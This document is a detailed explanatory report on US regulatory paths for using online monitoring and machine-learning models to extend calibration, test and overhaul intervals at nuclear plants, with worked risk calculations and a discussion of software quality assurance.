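The NRC first approved this kind of monitoring in 2000, with 14 conditions. Shumaker writes in *Resolving the Regulatory Issues with Implementation of Online Monitoring Technologies* that the industry found a few of them too restrictive and expensive. By the end of 2006, only one US plant had applied to use the method, and none had adopted it. Hashemian says interest was also low because many US plants had moved calibration work out of their refueling outages and had less to gain.

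AMS tried again in 2020 with a topical report, AMS-TR-0720. A topical report describes a method in detail so that the NRC can review it once for use at many plants. The NRC found AMS-TR-0720 acceptable in a safety evaluation dated August 11, 2021.

The reviewers began with 35 failure modes that EPRI had identified across three types of transmitter. Comparing average readings can detect 31 of them. Three of the other four are changes in the viscosity of the oil that carries pressure inside the instrument, one for each type. The NRC expected these only in conditions beyond the transmitters' design limits. The last is a blockage in the tiny holes that the oil flows through, which can slow a transmitter's response without changing its steady reading. Manual calibration doesn't detect this blockage either, so calibrating less often wouldn't make it harder to find.

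AMS added a separate check for slow transmitters, called noise analysis. The pressure in a running plant always fluctuates slightly, and a slow transmitter smooths out the faster fluctuations. For a simple instrument with time constant τ, the fraction of a fluctuation of frequency f that reaches the output is:

1 / √(1 + (2πfτ)²)

A transmitter with a time constant of 0.1 seconds passes on about 85 percent of a fluctuation that repeats once a second. If a blockage raises the time constant to 0.5 seconds, the transmitter passes on only 30 percent. The difference is visible in recordings made while the plant runs, if the software samples the signal fast enough.

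The NRC was most concerned about shared drift. If every transmitter in a group drifts by the same amount, the average drifts with them and no deviation appears. AMS supplied data on hundreds of calibrations, and none of the disagreements between monitoring and manual calibration came from shared drift. The NRC still required technicians to calibrate at least one transmitter in each group within a backstop interval. Engineers set the interval from the group's performance record and shorten it if the group seems more prone to shared drift. The calibration also ties the group's readings to an outside reference standard, which a comparison within the group can't do.

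Several other conditions make the method cautious:

- The alarm limit has to be stricter than the drift that the plant's safety calculations allow.
- If engineers can't show that a transmitter is accurate in the part of its range that normal operation doesn't reach, they have to leave it on the fixed schedule.
- Analysts have to blame the transmitter for any error in the signal until tests show that another part of the circuit caused it.
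- A plant that no longer tests response times because it relies on regular calibration has to check that its reasons still hold.

The approval covers only pressure, level and flow transmitters that work by sensing pressure. Other sensors need a separate review, and plants still have to run functional tests on each instrument channel.

### Adoption in the United States and France

AMS names Vogtle 1 and 2 in Georgia as the first US reactors to use the approved report. The NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2022) lists a meeting that September about the plant's request to replace fixed calibration intervals with condition-based ones.

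The largest approval so far came on April 10, 2026, when the NRC amended the licenses of seven Duke Energy reactors at the Brunswick, Catawba, McGuire and Robinson plants, six months after Duke applied. McGuire had tried the method on nearly 200 transmitters in an NRC research project in the mid-1990s, about 30 years before the plant could use it in place of routine calibration.

*Issuance of Amendments to Revise Technical Specifications to Use Online Monitoring Methodology* (Williams, 2026) sets out the new license text. Each plant keeps a list of the transmitters in its program. Analysts use the monitoring data to decide which ones need a calibration check, and technicians check those at the next refueling outage. Technicians must also check any transmitter the analysts did not evaluate, so missing data leads to an extra check instead of a longer interval.

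Before approving the change, NRC staff audited Duke's alarm limits, list of suitable transmitters, backstop calculations and data procedures. They had also inspected how AMS controls the quality of its software. The plants can now decide at each outage which transmitters to calibrate without asking the NRC to approve each date, as long as they follow the method and stay within the backstop.

According to an undated AMS marketing page, six reactors have approval and requests have been submitted for 11 more. In its marketing, AMS also claims that a typical pressurized water reactor with four coolant loops can avoid about 100 calibrations per cycle, and that intervals can reach 12 or more operating cycles. With 18-month cycles, that is at least 18 years, more than twice Sizewell B's limit. These are a vendor's claims, and each plant's interval depends on its own backstop calculations.

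The French utility EDF started earlier. According to Hashemian, by 2006 it had for more than a decade used similar techniques to schedule transmitter calibrations. EDF did this mainly to reduce human error and avoid damaging equipment.

Topical reports on condition monitoring now also address equipment other than transmitters. The NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* covers an AMS method for monitoring the aging of electrical cables.

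### Check valves

A check valve closes by itself when the flow reverses. It usually has no motor, and so no motor current to record, and technicians often can't see the position of its disc from outside. They can test the valve with flow, listen for the disc with acoustic sensors, locate it with ultrasound, or take the valve apart.

The ASME operation and maintenance code allows a condition-monitoring program as an alternative to its standard check valve tests. Engineers group valves that have similar designs and working conditions. They identify how the valves in each group are likely to fail and choose tests or inspections that would reveal those failures. If the results are good, they can lengthen the interval by one fuel cycle at a time, up to a maximum that depends on the size of the group:

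| Valves in the group | Longest interval for each valve | Longest gap between checks within the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | Not applicable |
| 2 | 12 years | 6 years |
| 3 | 12 years | 4.5 years |
| 4 or more | 16 years | 4.5 years |

Larger groups have longer limits because a check of one valve is also evidence about the others. In a group of four, technicians might examine one valve every four years, so each valve is examined every 16 years. They should find wear that affects the whole group well before then. But a defect in only one valve, such as a badly fitted hinge pin, could stay hidden for up to 16 years if nothing else reveals it. Grouping therefore protects better against shared faults than individual ones, and the reverse is true of comparing transmitters.

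Extending the interval in steps lets engineers see the valves' condition at each new age before extending it again. But this is slow, because going from three years to 12 in 18-month steps takes six extensions, and the plant has to collect evidence at each stage.

In May 2026, Iyengar reported that NRC researchers were still investigating methods that could replace quarterly check valve tests and developing criteria for evaluating those methods.

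### Where plants use machine learning today

Machine learning is already in commercial use at nuclear plants, mostly on equipment that produces electricity. Some utilities and vendors run monitoring centers, where analysts watch data from several plants and contact the affected plant when a model raises an alarm.

At the NRC's May 2026 meeting, where Iyengar spoke, Curtiss-Wright said its analysts routinely review the models, report changes to the plant, adjust models that no longer fit, and meet with the plant's engineers. Besides the tripped oil pump, they also found hot bearings that needed only a flush of the cooling water and filter, sensors stuck at one value, and other unreliable instruments. One difficulty they listed was not knowing what the plant was doing. An analyst far from the site can mistake a planned change in operation for a fault.

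Metroscope described software that compares the readings from the whole system with a table of how each fault would change them, so it can identify several faults at once and estimate their sizes. Ordinary software flags abnormal readings, and some programs then apply fixed rules to suggest a cause. The company claims that more than 80 plants use its software and that it is 90 percent reliable in steam cycles, the part of a plant that turns steam into electricity. Metroscope does not explain in its slides how it measured reliability.

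Evidence is also much easier to collect from steam cycles. Demonstrating 83 percent coverage requires 17 faults. At Metroscope's estimate of five faults a month, one plant could supply them in less than four months, compared with about 19 years for the fleet of 100 standby pumps.

Some of this work is moving closer to safety equipment. Metroscope has demonstrated its diagnostics on an auxiliary system at a US boiling water reactor, in a federally funded project to cut the cost of operating and maintaining safety-related auxiliary systems. It also proposes software that would recommend what maintenance to do, when and why, with a record linking each recommendation to the sensor readings. But none of the examples at the meeting involved a longer interval for safety equipment.

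Language-model assistants such as NIVA retrieve documents for staff and do not set maintenance intervals. An assistant might help an engineer find a pump's old test reports, but it does not measure the pump's condition. Idaho National Laboratory is developing a tool to help engineers find the cause of a fault. It collects alarm logs, work orders and system diagrams, lists possible causes, and ranks them by the evidence for and against each one. The engineer still decides what to repair and when.

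### Applying the precedents to a learned model

A machine-learning model for an emergency pump would lack most of what made the transmitter program acceptable. Four transmitters measure the same pressure at the same time, so three can check the fourth, but an emergency pump may have only one sensor on a particular bearing. Engineers could compare the pump with the matching one in the other train, but the two might run on different days, and a difference between them would not show which one is abnormal.

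A learned model can fill the gap by estimating the bearing temperature from other readings. The uncertainty of that estimate is harder to calculate than that of an average, which follows from the accuracy and number of the instruments. The model's uncertainty also depends on how closely current conditions resemble the training data, as the drop in performance on Hope Creek's later records showed.

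The NRC could also compare AMS's method with a list of 35 failure modes and see which four it missed. Engineers can make a similar list for a pump, but they would have to test the model on each item. The NRC's own recirculation pump detector found all six malfunctions it was designed to detect but missed a leaking heat exchanger tube.

Monitoring results are also harder to check for pumps than for transmitters. Each manual calibration showed whether a transmitter had drifted, and plants had decades of such records. A successful pump test shows that the pump worked that day, but gives much less information about how worn it is. Measuring wear at every overhaul would give plants evidence closer to what they had for transmitters.

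False alarms are also more disruptive for pumps than for instruments. Hashemian estimates that an unnecessary calibration takes two people about two hours in containment. An unnecessary overhaul can take a pump out of service for days and introduce new faults, so engineers can't set alarm limits as tightly for pumps as for instruments.

The backstop interval and the stepwise extension are the easiest features to copy. They do not depend on how the model works, and they limit the harm if the model is wrong. A plant could add one fuel cycle to a pump's overhaul interval, measure the wear, and extend the interval again only if the wear matched the model's predictions.

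By 2006, AMS had started to use models learned from plant data, instead of averages, to check transmitters on the steam side of Sizewell B that had no duplicates to compare with. Those transmitters were a sensible place to start because technicians could still calibrate each one by hand and check the model's answer. The NRC's 2021 approval is based on comparing redundant transmitters, so a US plant would need a separate review to use such a model for safety equipment.

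## What US rules require before an interval is changed

Duke Energy needed amendments to its licenses before monitoring could decide which transmitters to calibrate. It could usually postpone the overhaul of a pump without asking the NRC at all. Different parts of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR) cover the two jobs. They give the licensee, the company that holds the plant's license and is legally responsible for its safety, different amounts of control:

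| Interval | Where the requirement is | Who can lengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Overhauls and most other preventive maintenance | Maintenance Rule, 10 CFR 50.65 | The licensee |
| Inservice tests of pumps and valves | ASME code, adopted in 10 CFR 50.55a | The licensee within the code, otherwise the NRC |
| Replacement of parts qualified for accident conditions | 10 CFR 50.49 | The licensee, with evidence that the part has life left |
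| Surveillance tests and calibrations | Technical specifications | The NRC, or the licensee under an approved program |

One emergency pump and its instruments can come under all four, so the same monitoring data may have to support several separate cases.

### Overhauls

The Maintenance Rule requires the licensee to monitor the performance or condition of important equipment against goals the licensee sets, and to take corrective action if the equipment falls short. The rule doesn't list maintenance intervals. If the licensee can show that preventive maintenance is keeping a pump reliable, it doesn't need specific goals for that pump. In practice, it still counts the pump's failures and hours out of service, and sets goals again if either gets too high.

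The licensee also has to evaluate its maintenance and monitoring at least once per refueling cycle, and at least every 24 months. This schedule applies only to the evaluation. Godbole and colleagues describe it as applying to the maintenance itself, which would mean that no overhaul interval could exceed two years.

In that evaluation, the licensee has to balance the failures that maintenance prevents against the time that equipment is out of service for maintenance. The illustrative component has a Weibull shape of 2.5 and a scale of 15 years. If an overhaul takes 72 hours and staff test the component every quarter, extending the overhaul interval from six years to eight reduces unavailability by 0.0003 because overhauls are less frequent. It also adds about 0.0011 because the component fails more often and each failure stays hidden until the next test. The longer interval therefore increases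 total unavailability unless monitoring catches about a quarter of the failures.

This rule already allows licensees to monitor the condition of equipment, so a learned model fits easily into it. The licensee can change the overhaul date without NRC approval, unless it has promised the NRC a particular interval. NRC inspectors can examine the reasoning afterward. But the rule sets no minimum for coverage or for the number of detected faults, so the quality of the evidence depends largely on the licensee's own standards.

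### Inservice tests

The NRC adopts the ASME operation and maintenance code in 10 CFR 50.55a, which makes the code's test intervals legally binding. The code normally requires plants to run a pump every quarter and give it a more demanding test every two years. A licensee can depart from these intervals in two ways.

A code case is an alternative that ASME has approved for a specific subject. Once the NRC has accepted a code case, any plant can use it, subject to the NRC's conditions. A licensee can also request an alternative for a particular plant, but the NRC has to authorize it before the plant uses it. The licensee has to show either that the alternative gives an acceptable level of quality and safety, or that following the code would cause hardship without a compensating gain in safety.

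ASME can also change the code itself, but a new edition becomes binding only after the NRC adopts it. In February 2026, the NRC proposed to approve the 2023 edition of ASME's boiler code (*Approval of the 2023 Edition of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers*, 2026). At the May 2026 meeting, Iyengar described plans to speed up such endorsements, partly by settling the NRC's position before the standards body takes its final vote. A future code case on condition monitoring could then reach plants sooner.

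The July 2025 study by Godbole and colleagues is the NRC's most direct look at whether advanced monitoring could meet inservice-testing requirements. The team, from Idaho National Laboratory, the University of Illinois and the NRC, used data on thermal barrier leaks of up to 5 gallons per minute to detect the start of a leak, and up to 50 gallons per minute to estimate its severity.

The team chose the neural network's settings using nested cross-validation, which keeps the data used for that choice separate from the data used to score the result. It then varied the inputs at random many times to see how much the estimated leak rate changed. To explain individual estimates, it used LIME, which fits a simple formula to the network's behavior around one estimate and shows which measurements influenced that estimate most. The study concludes that this kind of monitoring can distinguish early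 degradation from normal variation with a confidence engineers can quantify.

A licensee could reasonably use the same steps to outline a request to the NRC: identify the degradation, choose the measurements, select and validate the model, quantify its uncertainty and explain its output. But the study's example is an easy one, because a reactor coolant pump runs continuously and the code's pump tests, which apply to pumps with an emergency power supply, normally don't cover it. The study has no legal force and does not change NRC guidance.

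For a standby pump, the hardest part of such a request would be addressing the pump's head, which no sensor can measure while the pump is idle. A licensee might be able to argue for fewer runs, each recorded in more detail, but would struggle to justify replacing the runs with a model.

### Replacement dates

10 CFR 50.49 requires licensees to replace or refurbish electrical equipment important to safety at the end of its qualified life, unless further qualification work shows that it has life left.

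Sensors can help here without any machine learning. Manufacturers usually calculate thermal life for an assumed temperature, and many rooms are cooler than that. The Arrhenius equation estimates how much longer a material lasts:

new life = old life × exp((E/k) × (1/T_actual − 1/T_assumed))

E is the activation energy, which describes how strongly heat speeds up the material's aging, k is Boltzmann's constant, and the temperatures are in kelvin. Suppose a seal has a qualified life of 10 years at 50 °C and an activation energy of 0.8 electronvolts. If temperature records show that the room stays at 45 °C, the calculated life rises to 15.7 years. With an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, the calculated life would be 14.8 years.

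The licensee can usually make this kind of change itself, as long as it documents the basis.

### The Surveillance Frequency Control Program

Each change to a surveillance interval originally needed a license amendment and an NRC review. The Surveillance Frequency Control Program replaces these separate reviews with a single amendment, which moves most intervals to a list that the licensee controls. The tests and their pass criteria stay in the license.

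The license also requires the plant to follow an approved method, NEI 04-10, whenever it changes the list. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US industry's trade association, published the method in *Risk-Informed Technical Specifications Initiative 5b* (2007).

According to the NRC, the program excludes intervals that depend on an event, belong to another program or are condition-based. A pump's head test is excluded because the inservice testing program sets its timing. The program can change a fixed interval from one month to three, but the exclusion rules out an interval that changes whenever a learned model updates its estimate. A plant would probably need its own amendment for that, as Duke did for its transmitters.

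NEI takes its numerical limits from an NRC document, Regulatory Guide 1.174. A second guide, 1.177, covers changes to technical specifications and refers back to 1.174 for the acceptable increase in risk from a longer test interval. The limits apply to the core damage frequency and to the large early release frequency, the yearly chance of an accident that releases a lot of radioactivity before people nearby have been able to leave:

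| Limit, per reactor per year | Core damage | Large early release |
|---|---|---|
| Increase from one changed interval | 1 in a million | 0.1 in a million |
| Increase from all changed intervals together | 10 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Plant's total risk when the cumulative limit applies | 100 in a million | 10 in a million |

The cumulative limit permits about ten changes that each use their full allowance, or fewer if their combined effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects.

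After the plant updates its risk model, analysts can remove from the running total any change that added less than 0.05 in a million to the core damage frequency. A hundred changes of 0.04 in a million each would add 4 in a million, or 40 percent of the cumulative limit, without counting toward it. They would still be part of the plant's total risk, as long as the updated model includes them.

Besides having acceptable numbers, the change has to comply with the regulations, keep adequate safety margins, preserve defense in depth and be monitored afterward. These are the other principles in Regulatory Guide 1.174, which NEI also follows. Defense in depth means several independent layers of protection, so that no single failure leads to a release. The NRC revised the guide in 2018 to expand its advice on defense in depth, according to a later NRC draft.

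### A diesel generator test, step by step

Suppose a plant has two emergency diesel generators. Operators start each one every 31 days and run it under load for at least an hour. The plant wants to do this every three months instead.

Staff propose changing a test's interval for many reasons, including cost, radiation dose, outage length, wear and the chance of a mistake during the test. For the diesels, the main reason might be wear from repeated starts. NEI expects a plant to move to the next usual interval, in this case from monthly to quarterly. A plant that wants to make a larger change should consider phasing it in.

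**Checking commitments.** Staff search for commitments to the NRC that depend on the old interval. If the plant can't change such a commitment without NRC approval, the process stops. Plants are likely to have made one about their diesels, because the NRC's rule on station blackout (the loss of both grid power and emergency AC power) led many to adopt a diesel reliability target of 95 or 97.5 percent. Plants commonly judge reliability from a diesel's last 20, 50 and 100 starts. If a diesel starts only for tests, 50 starts take about four years with monthly tests and more than 12 years with quarterly tests.

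Engineers review the equipment's test history, experience at other plants, the manufacturer's recommendations and the relevant codes. They also check whether the test itself keeps the equipment in good order, for example by lubricating bearings or wiping oxide from electrical contacts. If it does, they have to limit the interval accordingly. The plant's safety analysis has to remain valid at the longest interval allowed, including the usual 25 percent extension. With that extension, tests scheduled every three months could be almost four months apart.

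Before calculating the risk, analysts use another NRC guide, 1.200, to check that the risk model is good enough. They then change the diesels' failure probabilities and recalculate the core damage frequency.

In a simplified example with illustrative figures, hidden faults arise in each diesel at a rate of 0.00001 per hour, and 5 percent of them also disable the other diesel. The plant loses grid power once every 33 years on average. If both diesels then fail to start, there is a 1 in 20 chance of core damage.

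With monthly tests, each diesel has a hidden fault about 0.37 percent of the time, and both have one about 0.020 percent of the time. With quarterly tests, the figures are 1.1 percent and 0.067 percent. The core damage frequency rises by 0.71 in a million per year, which is within the limit of 1 in a million. If one in ten of these accidents led to a large early release, the increase in the frequency of such releases would also be within its limit.

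The margin also has to cover the risk from fires, earthquakes, other external hazards and accidents during shutdown. Analysts can leave one of these out of the sum if a cautious estimate shows that it adds less than 0.1 in a million to the core damage frequency and less than 0.01 in a million to the large early release frequency. A real model would also include the chance that one diesel is under repair or stops while running.

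The calculation assumes that every fault develops while the diesel is idle. NEI requires this assumption unless the plant has data or engineering analysis to justify another one. If the stress of starting caused half of the failures, a longer interval would not add to that half, and the increase would be only 0.33 in a million.

To test their assumptions, analysts repeat the calculation with the failure rate tripled, including the rate of shared failures. This raises the increase in core damage frequency to 3.1 in a million, more than four times the original figure, because the chance of two independent faults rises with the square of the rate.

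This is over the limit, but NEI still lets the proposal go forward if the original calculation met the limits and staff can give other reasons for confidence. They might point to similar diesels that have done well with quarterly tests, or to the time a diesel spends out of service for monthly tests.

A panel at the plant approves or rejects the new interval. NEI's sample form lists the managers of engineering, maintenance and operations, a risk engineer, the Maintenance Rule coordinator, a work management representative, the surveillance test coordinator and an engineer who knows the equipment. The NRC can audit the record but does not approve individual changes.

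The panel can require the plant to phase in the change. For example, it might let the plant test one diesel quarterly while the other stays on monthly tests for a year.

After an interval is extended, staff monitor the equipment and report the results to the panel. If a diesel generator fails a test, they must assess whether the longer interval contributed. If it did, the panel restores the previous interval.

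After a first extension, NEI asks for three successful tests in a row before the plant can extend the interval again, or two if the current interval is longer than six months. A plant starting quarterly testing would therefore need at least nine months to reach six-monthly tests and another 18 to reach yearly ones. Three successes are weak evidence by themselves, because at 95 percent confidence they are compatible with a diesel that fails up to 63 percent of its tests.

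### Where a learned model would help

Monitoring the diesels with a model could strengthen the weakest part of this case, the calculation with the tripled failure rate. The next table shows the results if monitoring catches half of the hidden faults in time to repair them.

| Quarterly tests | Increase in core damage frequency, per year |
|---|---|
| Expected failure rate, no monitoring | 0.71 in a million |
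| Tripled rate, no monitoring | 3.1 in a million |
| Tripled rate, monitoring catches half of all faults | 0.64 in a million |
| Tripled rate, monitoring catches half of the individual faults but no shared ones | 1.9 in a million |

With 50 percent coverage, the proposal would meet the limit even at the tripled rate, unless the model missed the shared faults, such as contaminated fuel in both tanks. The panel would therefore need to know which faults the model had detected, as well as how many.

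NEI's method does not describe how to subtract faults that monitoring would catch. A plant could present a calculation that subtracts them to the panel as supporting evidence. To use the lower failure rate in the main calculation, the plant would probably need the NRC's approval first, because its license requires it to follow the approved method.

Engineers could also use monitoring evidence earlier. Detailed recordings of past starts might help them distinguish faults that develop on standby from damage caused by starting. In the equipment review, NEI asks about early detection of problems that could lead to common-cause failures and about other tests that cover the same equipment. A model's record would be relevant to both.

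Machine learning may be most useful after the interval is changed. At the assumed failure rate, the two diesels together would average one failure every 5.7 years. They would have to go 5.7 years without a failure before the plant could rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a rate three times as high. NEI accepts that it could take several years to collect enough data. *A Bayesian Method for Estimating Potential Impact of Increase in STI* (Cofre-Martel, Rochon and colleagues, 2022) proposes a statistical method for estimating how a longer surveillance test interval (STI) affects failure rates. Measurements of wear or starting performance could show a decline much sooner than a count of failures.

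The panel would have good reason to question the model closely. Going from monthly to quarterly tests triples the interval, so the model needs 67 percent coverage to keep hidden faults from increasing. To demonstrate that coverage, it would have to catch eight out of eight separate faults. The panel might accept lower coverage, since the NRC's limits allow a small increase in risk, but it should know whether it is requiring no increase in hidden faults or allowing a small increase in risk.

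The NRC would also want to know what the model can detect while a diesel generator is idle, and how well the model would work with only a third as many test runs to train on.

Two of the defense-in-depth criteria apply directly to learned models. The first is to avoid relying too heavily on programs and procedures to compensate for design weaknesses. A monitoring program is one such measure, and it works only as long as people maintain the sensors and respond to alarms. The second is to assess whether a change could introduce new common-cause failures, and a model shared by both diesels could introduce one. A sensible panel would ask for a rule that returns the diesels to monthly tests when the model is out of service or has changed significantly.

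### Equipment of low safety significance

Some equipment is classified as safety-related but contributes very little to the plant's risk. The NRC developed 10 CFR 50.69 as an alternative in which the treatment of equipment depends on its safety significance. With a license amendment, a licensee can sort its equipment into four classes and relax many requirements for the less important items.

| | High safety significance | Low safety significance |
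|---|---|---|
| Safety-related | RISC-1 | RISC-3 |
| Not safety-related | RISC-2 | RISC-4 |

The biggest change is for RISC-3 equipment. The licensee no longer has to follow the code's inservice testing requirements, the qualification requirements of 10 CFR 50.49 or most of the Maintenance Rule. It still has to test and inspect the equipment and have reasonable confidence that the equipment would work in an accident. Surveillance tests in the technical specifications still apply.

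A RISC-3 pump would be a good first place to try a learned model, because the licensee has more freedom to set the test interval and an error would do less harm. But emergency diesels and the main emergency cooling pumps will usually be in RISC-1, where 10 CFR 50.69 does not relax the requirements.

The classes may also affect how closely the NRC examines a monitoring system. Iyengar described a proposed approach that considers four factors:

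- the equipment's class
- whether the system describes, diagnoses or predicts
- what would happen if it malfunctioned or led to a wrong action
- how well established the technology is

A new kind of model that predicted the remaining life of a RISC-1 pump would need much more review than an alarm that used a proven method on a RISC-3 fan.

The same equipment can rank differently under different rules. When the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania applied to control its own surveillance intervals, the NRC asked in its *Request for Additional Information on Limerick's License Amendment Request* whether the plant would use its Maintenance Rule categories, the guidance for 10 CFR 50.69 or a combination. A plant that wants to justify monitoring by citing low safety significance has to specify which ranking it means.

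### The 2026 rewrite of NRC rules

On May 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to revise its regulations and guidance. The NRC released its main proposal for reactors on July 1, 2026, and calls it the most comprehensive update to nuclear plant licensing in decades. The proposal is 553 pages long and combines 17 sets of changes, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

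Very little of it concerns maintenance intervals. The table lists the changes that Power Magazine reports for each of the rules discussed here.

| Rule | Change in the July 2026 proposal |
|---|---|
| Maintenance Rule (50.65) | None reported |
| Inservice tests (50.55a) | Licensees could request alternatives to any requirement in the section |
| Qualified equipment (50.49) | Removal of an outdated footnote and a revised definition of design basis events |
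| Surveillance tests (technical specifications) | None reported |
| Low-significance equipment (50.69) | None reported |

The change to 10 CFR 50.55a is meant to add flexibility without requiring exemptions, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*. However, licensees can already request alternatives to the inservice testing requirements, and the two grounds for approval would stay the same. A plant that wanted to use a learned model in place of some pump tests would therefore need the same evidence as before.

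The new definition of design basis events, the accidents that a plant's safety equipment must be able to handle, could indirectly affect replacement dates. The NRC wants to concentrate on credible, realistic accidents. If a plant had to consider fewer or milder ones, some parts might need less demanding qualification. The proposal would not let condition monitoring replace that qualification.

The proposal also covers 10 CFR 50.59, which determines when a plant can make a change without NRC approval. It would let licensees use risk calculations to show that a change has no more than a minimal effect on safety. This might make it easier to install new monitoring equipment or to change a maintenance practice described in the plant's safety analysis. Any change to the technical specifications, including a change to a surveillance interval, would still need a license amendment.

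The same section would let licensees change some methods of safety analysis without prior approval if they follow an NRC-approved program for validating models and quantifying their uncertainty. The NRC would then review the validation process instead of each model. This could become an important precedent for machine learning models, although the proposal does not mention maintenance scheduling. A separate part of the proposal would give some applicants an alternative to the current quality assurance rules.

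The NRC also proposed on July 1 to remove the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" and rely on explicit limits instead. NEI lists lower doses among its reasons for testing less often. If the NRC adopts the change, that argument may be weaker, though less frequent testing would still save plants labor.

The July proposal is not yet in force. In February 2026, the NRC planned to issue the final rule by November 23. A timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), current as of September 1, gives a later date of February 26, 2027. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh said in July that the commission aimed to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

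The NRC proposed a second set of changes to its reactor regulations in September. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists ten of them, including a more flexible approach to earthquake design, changes to control room staffing and less routine reporting. None of the ten is about maintenance or test intervals, but one would update how the NRC imposes new requirements on existing plants. That could affect how easily the NRC could later require safeguards for monitoring systems.

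*Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reports that in October the NRC completed the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order. The rule lets applicants for commercial reactor licenses use earlier authorizations of demonstration reactors by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. It does not affect maintenance intervals at existing plants.

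For now, a plant that wants to use machine learning to change an interval must follow the existing rules. Nieh has warned that risk-informed programs could be available but too difficult to use, as happened with transmitter monitoring after 2000.

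## What must be shown about the machine-learning system itself

A plant could follow every rule for changing an interval and still rely on bad software. The panel in the diesel example would want to know how the developers built and tested the model, who can change it, and what happens if it is wrong. In the United States, the basic requirements come from quality-assurance rules that the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, issued in 1970, long before plants used machine learning.

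### Quality assurance for software that only gives advice

Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50 covers activities that affect the safety-related functions of a plant's equipment, including maintenance, testing and repair. Software can therefore come under the rules if engineers rely on its output to decide how to maintain a pump, even if it doesn't control the pump.

How much quality assurance the software needs depends largely on what staff do when it raises no alarm. If a plant keeps its fixed schedule and uses alarms only to bring work forward, a fault the model misses leaves the plant no worse off than it would be without the model. But if engineers skip a test because there has been no alarm, a missed fault stays hidden for longer, and the plant is relying on the model for safety. The same program could therefore be an ordinary office tool at one plant and need full quality assurance at another.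 Appendix B has no specific test for when advisory software needs that assurance, so the licensee must decide and defend the decision to inspectors.

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC paper that sets no requirements, suggests asking whether the software could introduce a fault, whether it could miss an existing one, and whether people can verify its output in another way. Mechanics can easily verify a recommendation to overhaul a pump, because they see the bearing when they open the machine. A recommendation to wait is much harder to verify without doing the work the model was supposed to save.

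What Appendix B requires also depends on the equipment's class. Appendix B does not apply to equipment that isn't safety-related, and a licensee that has adopted 10 CFR 50.69 doesn't have to apply it to RISC-3 equipment. Where it does apply, the licensee can match the controls to the equipment's importance to safety.

Appendix B has 18 criteria. The table shows the requirements that cause the most trouble for a trained model.

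| Requirement | Conventional program | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| State what the software must do | "Raise an alarm above 90 °C" | "Raise an alarm on abnormal behavior", with normal behavior defined by the training data |
| Have someone independent verify it | A second engineer checks the code and repeats the calculation | The code is easy to check, but the behavior depends on thousands of fitted numbers |
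| Control changes | Engineers review the lines that changed | Retraining can change every number at once |
| Keep records | Code, test results and approvals | Also the training data, the cleaning steps and the settings used in training |
| Accept commercial software | Test the functions the plant relies on | The vendor may keep the training data secret or update the model remotely |

Plants often buy software from companies that don't have an Appendix B program. They can still use it for safety-related work after commercial-grade dedication. Engineers list the characteristics the software must have to perform its safety function, then confirm that it has them by testing the software, examining the supplier's controls or reviewing its past performance. The NRC has endorsed an EPRI guide to dedicating design and analysis software.

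For a pump-monitoring model, that list would include coverage of each important failure mode, the false-alarm rate, the operating conditions in which it works, and its response to missing data. Engineers can test the response to missing data in an afternoon by disconnecting a sensor. Confirming coverage could take decades, because the 18-month interval requires the model to detect 17 real faults without a miss. The NRC could inspect AMS's software controls before approving Duke's program without facing this problem, because anyone can repeat AMS's weighted average by hand.

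The NRC's July 2026 proposal would let licensees choose a new set of quality-assurance criteria. The American Nuclear Society calls these criteria streamlined, and the NRC calls them internationally aligned. They might reduce paperwork, but a plant would still have to find out which faults its machine-learning model misses.

### Retraining and drift

The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC distinguish two ways a model goes out of date. In data drift, the training data no longer represent the conditions the model operates in. For a pump, that might happen in a summer when the river is warmer than in any earlier record. In model drift, the relationship the model learned no longer holds. For example, a new impeller might change how much current the motor draws at a given flow.

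Retraining can correct both problems, but the regulators warn that it can introduce new biases or overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training data. It also makes earlier test results obsolete, because they describe a model that the plant no longer uses.

A plant can deal with this by treating each trained model as a separate item with its own version number. Each version would include the fitted parameters, the alarm threshold, the data-cleaning steps and a record of the training data. Staff would run a retrained version alongside the old one, test it on stored recordings of real faults, and use it to set maintenance intervals only after an independent reviewer had approved it. They would keep the old version in case the new one did worse.

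Some models keep learning while in service, which leaves no fixed version to test. Learning in service may be useful for software that has to react within seconds, but maintenance decisions are usually months apart, so a plant has time to freeze the model and test it before each change.

Recordings of real faults are scarce. Suppose a fleet has collected 17 and its model detected them all, which is barely enough to demonstrate the coverage needed for testing every 18 months. If the developers then use eight to retrain the model or adjust its threshold, only nine are left for a fair test. Detecting all nine demonstrates about 72 percent coverage, too little even for yearly testing. Developers can avoid part of the problem by training only on healthy data, but they still have to set the threshold without looking at the faults they will use for testing.

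New parts change a pump's normal readings, so staff may have to retrain the model just after an overhaul, when a maintenance mistake is most likely to be present. If mechanics have misaligned the shaft, the model learns the extra vibration as normal. Staff should use conventional measurements to confirm that the pump is healthy before they collect new training data.

The plant also needs a rule for periods when the model can't be relied on. Software can flag any new set of readings that falls outside the range of the training data. Engineers could then treat the pump as unmonitored and return it to its old test interval. Duke's transmitter program has a similar rule for missing data.

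### Protecting the model from tampering

10 CFR 73.54 requires US plants to protect the digital systems that support safety functions from cyberattack. Many plants send data to their office networks through devices that allow traffic in only one direction. An attacker who broke into a monitoring center could not use such a link to reach the pump.

The attacker could still do harm by preventing the model from raising alarms. Changing one alarm threshold or adding faulty readings to the training data might be enough, and staff would then postpone maintenance themselves. Vilim and colleagues include altered training data, model tampering and insecure configuration files among the risks a reviewer should consider. Ordinary controls help, such as restricting who can change the files and checking that the approved version is running.

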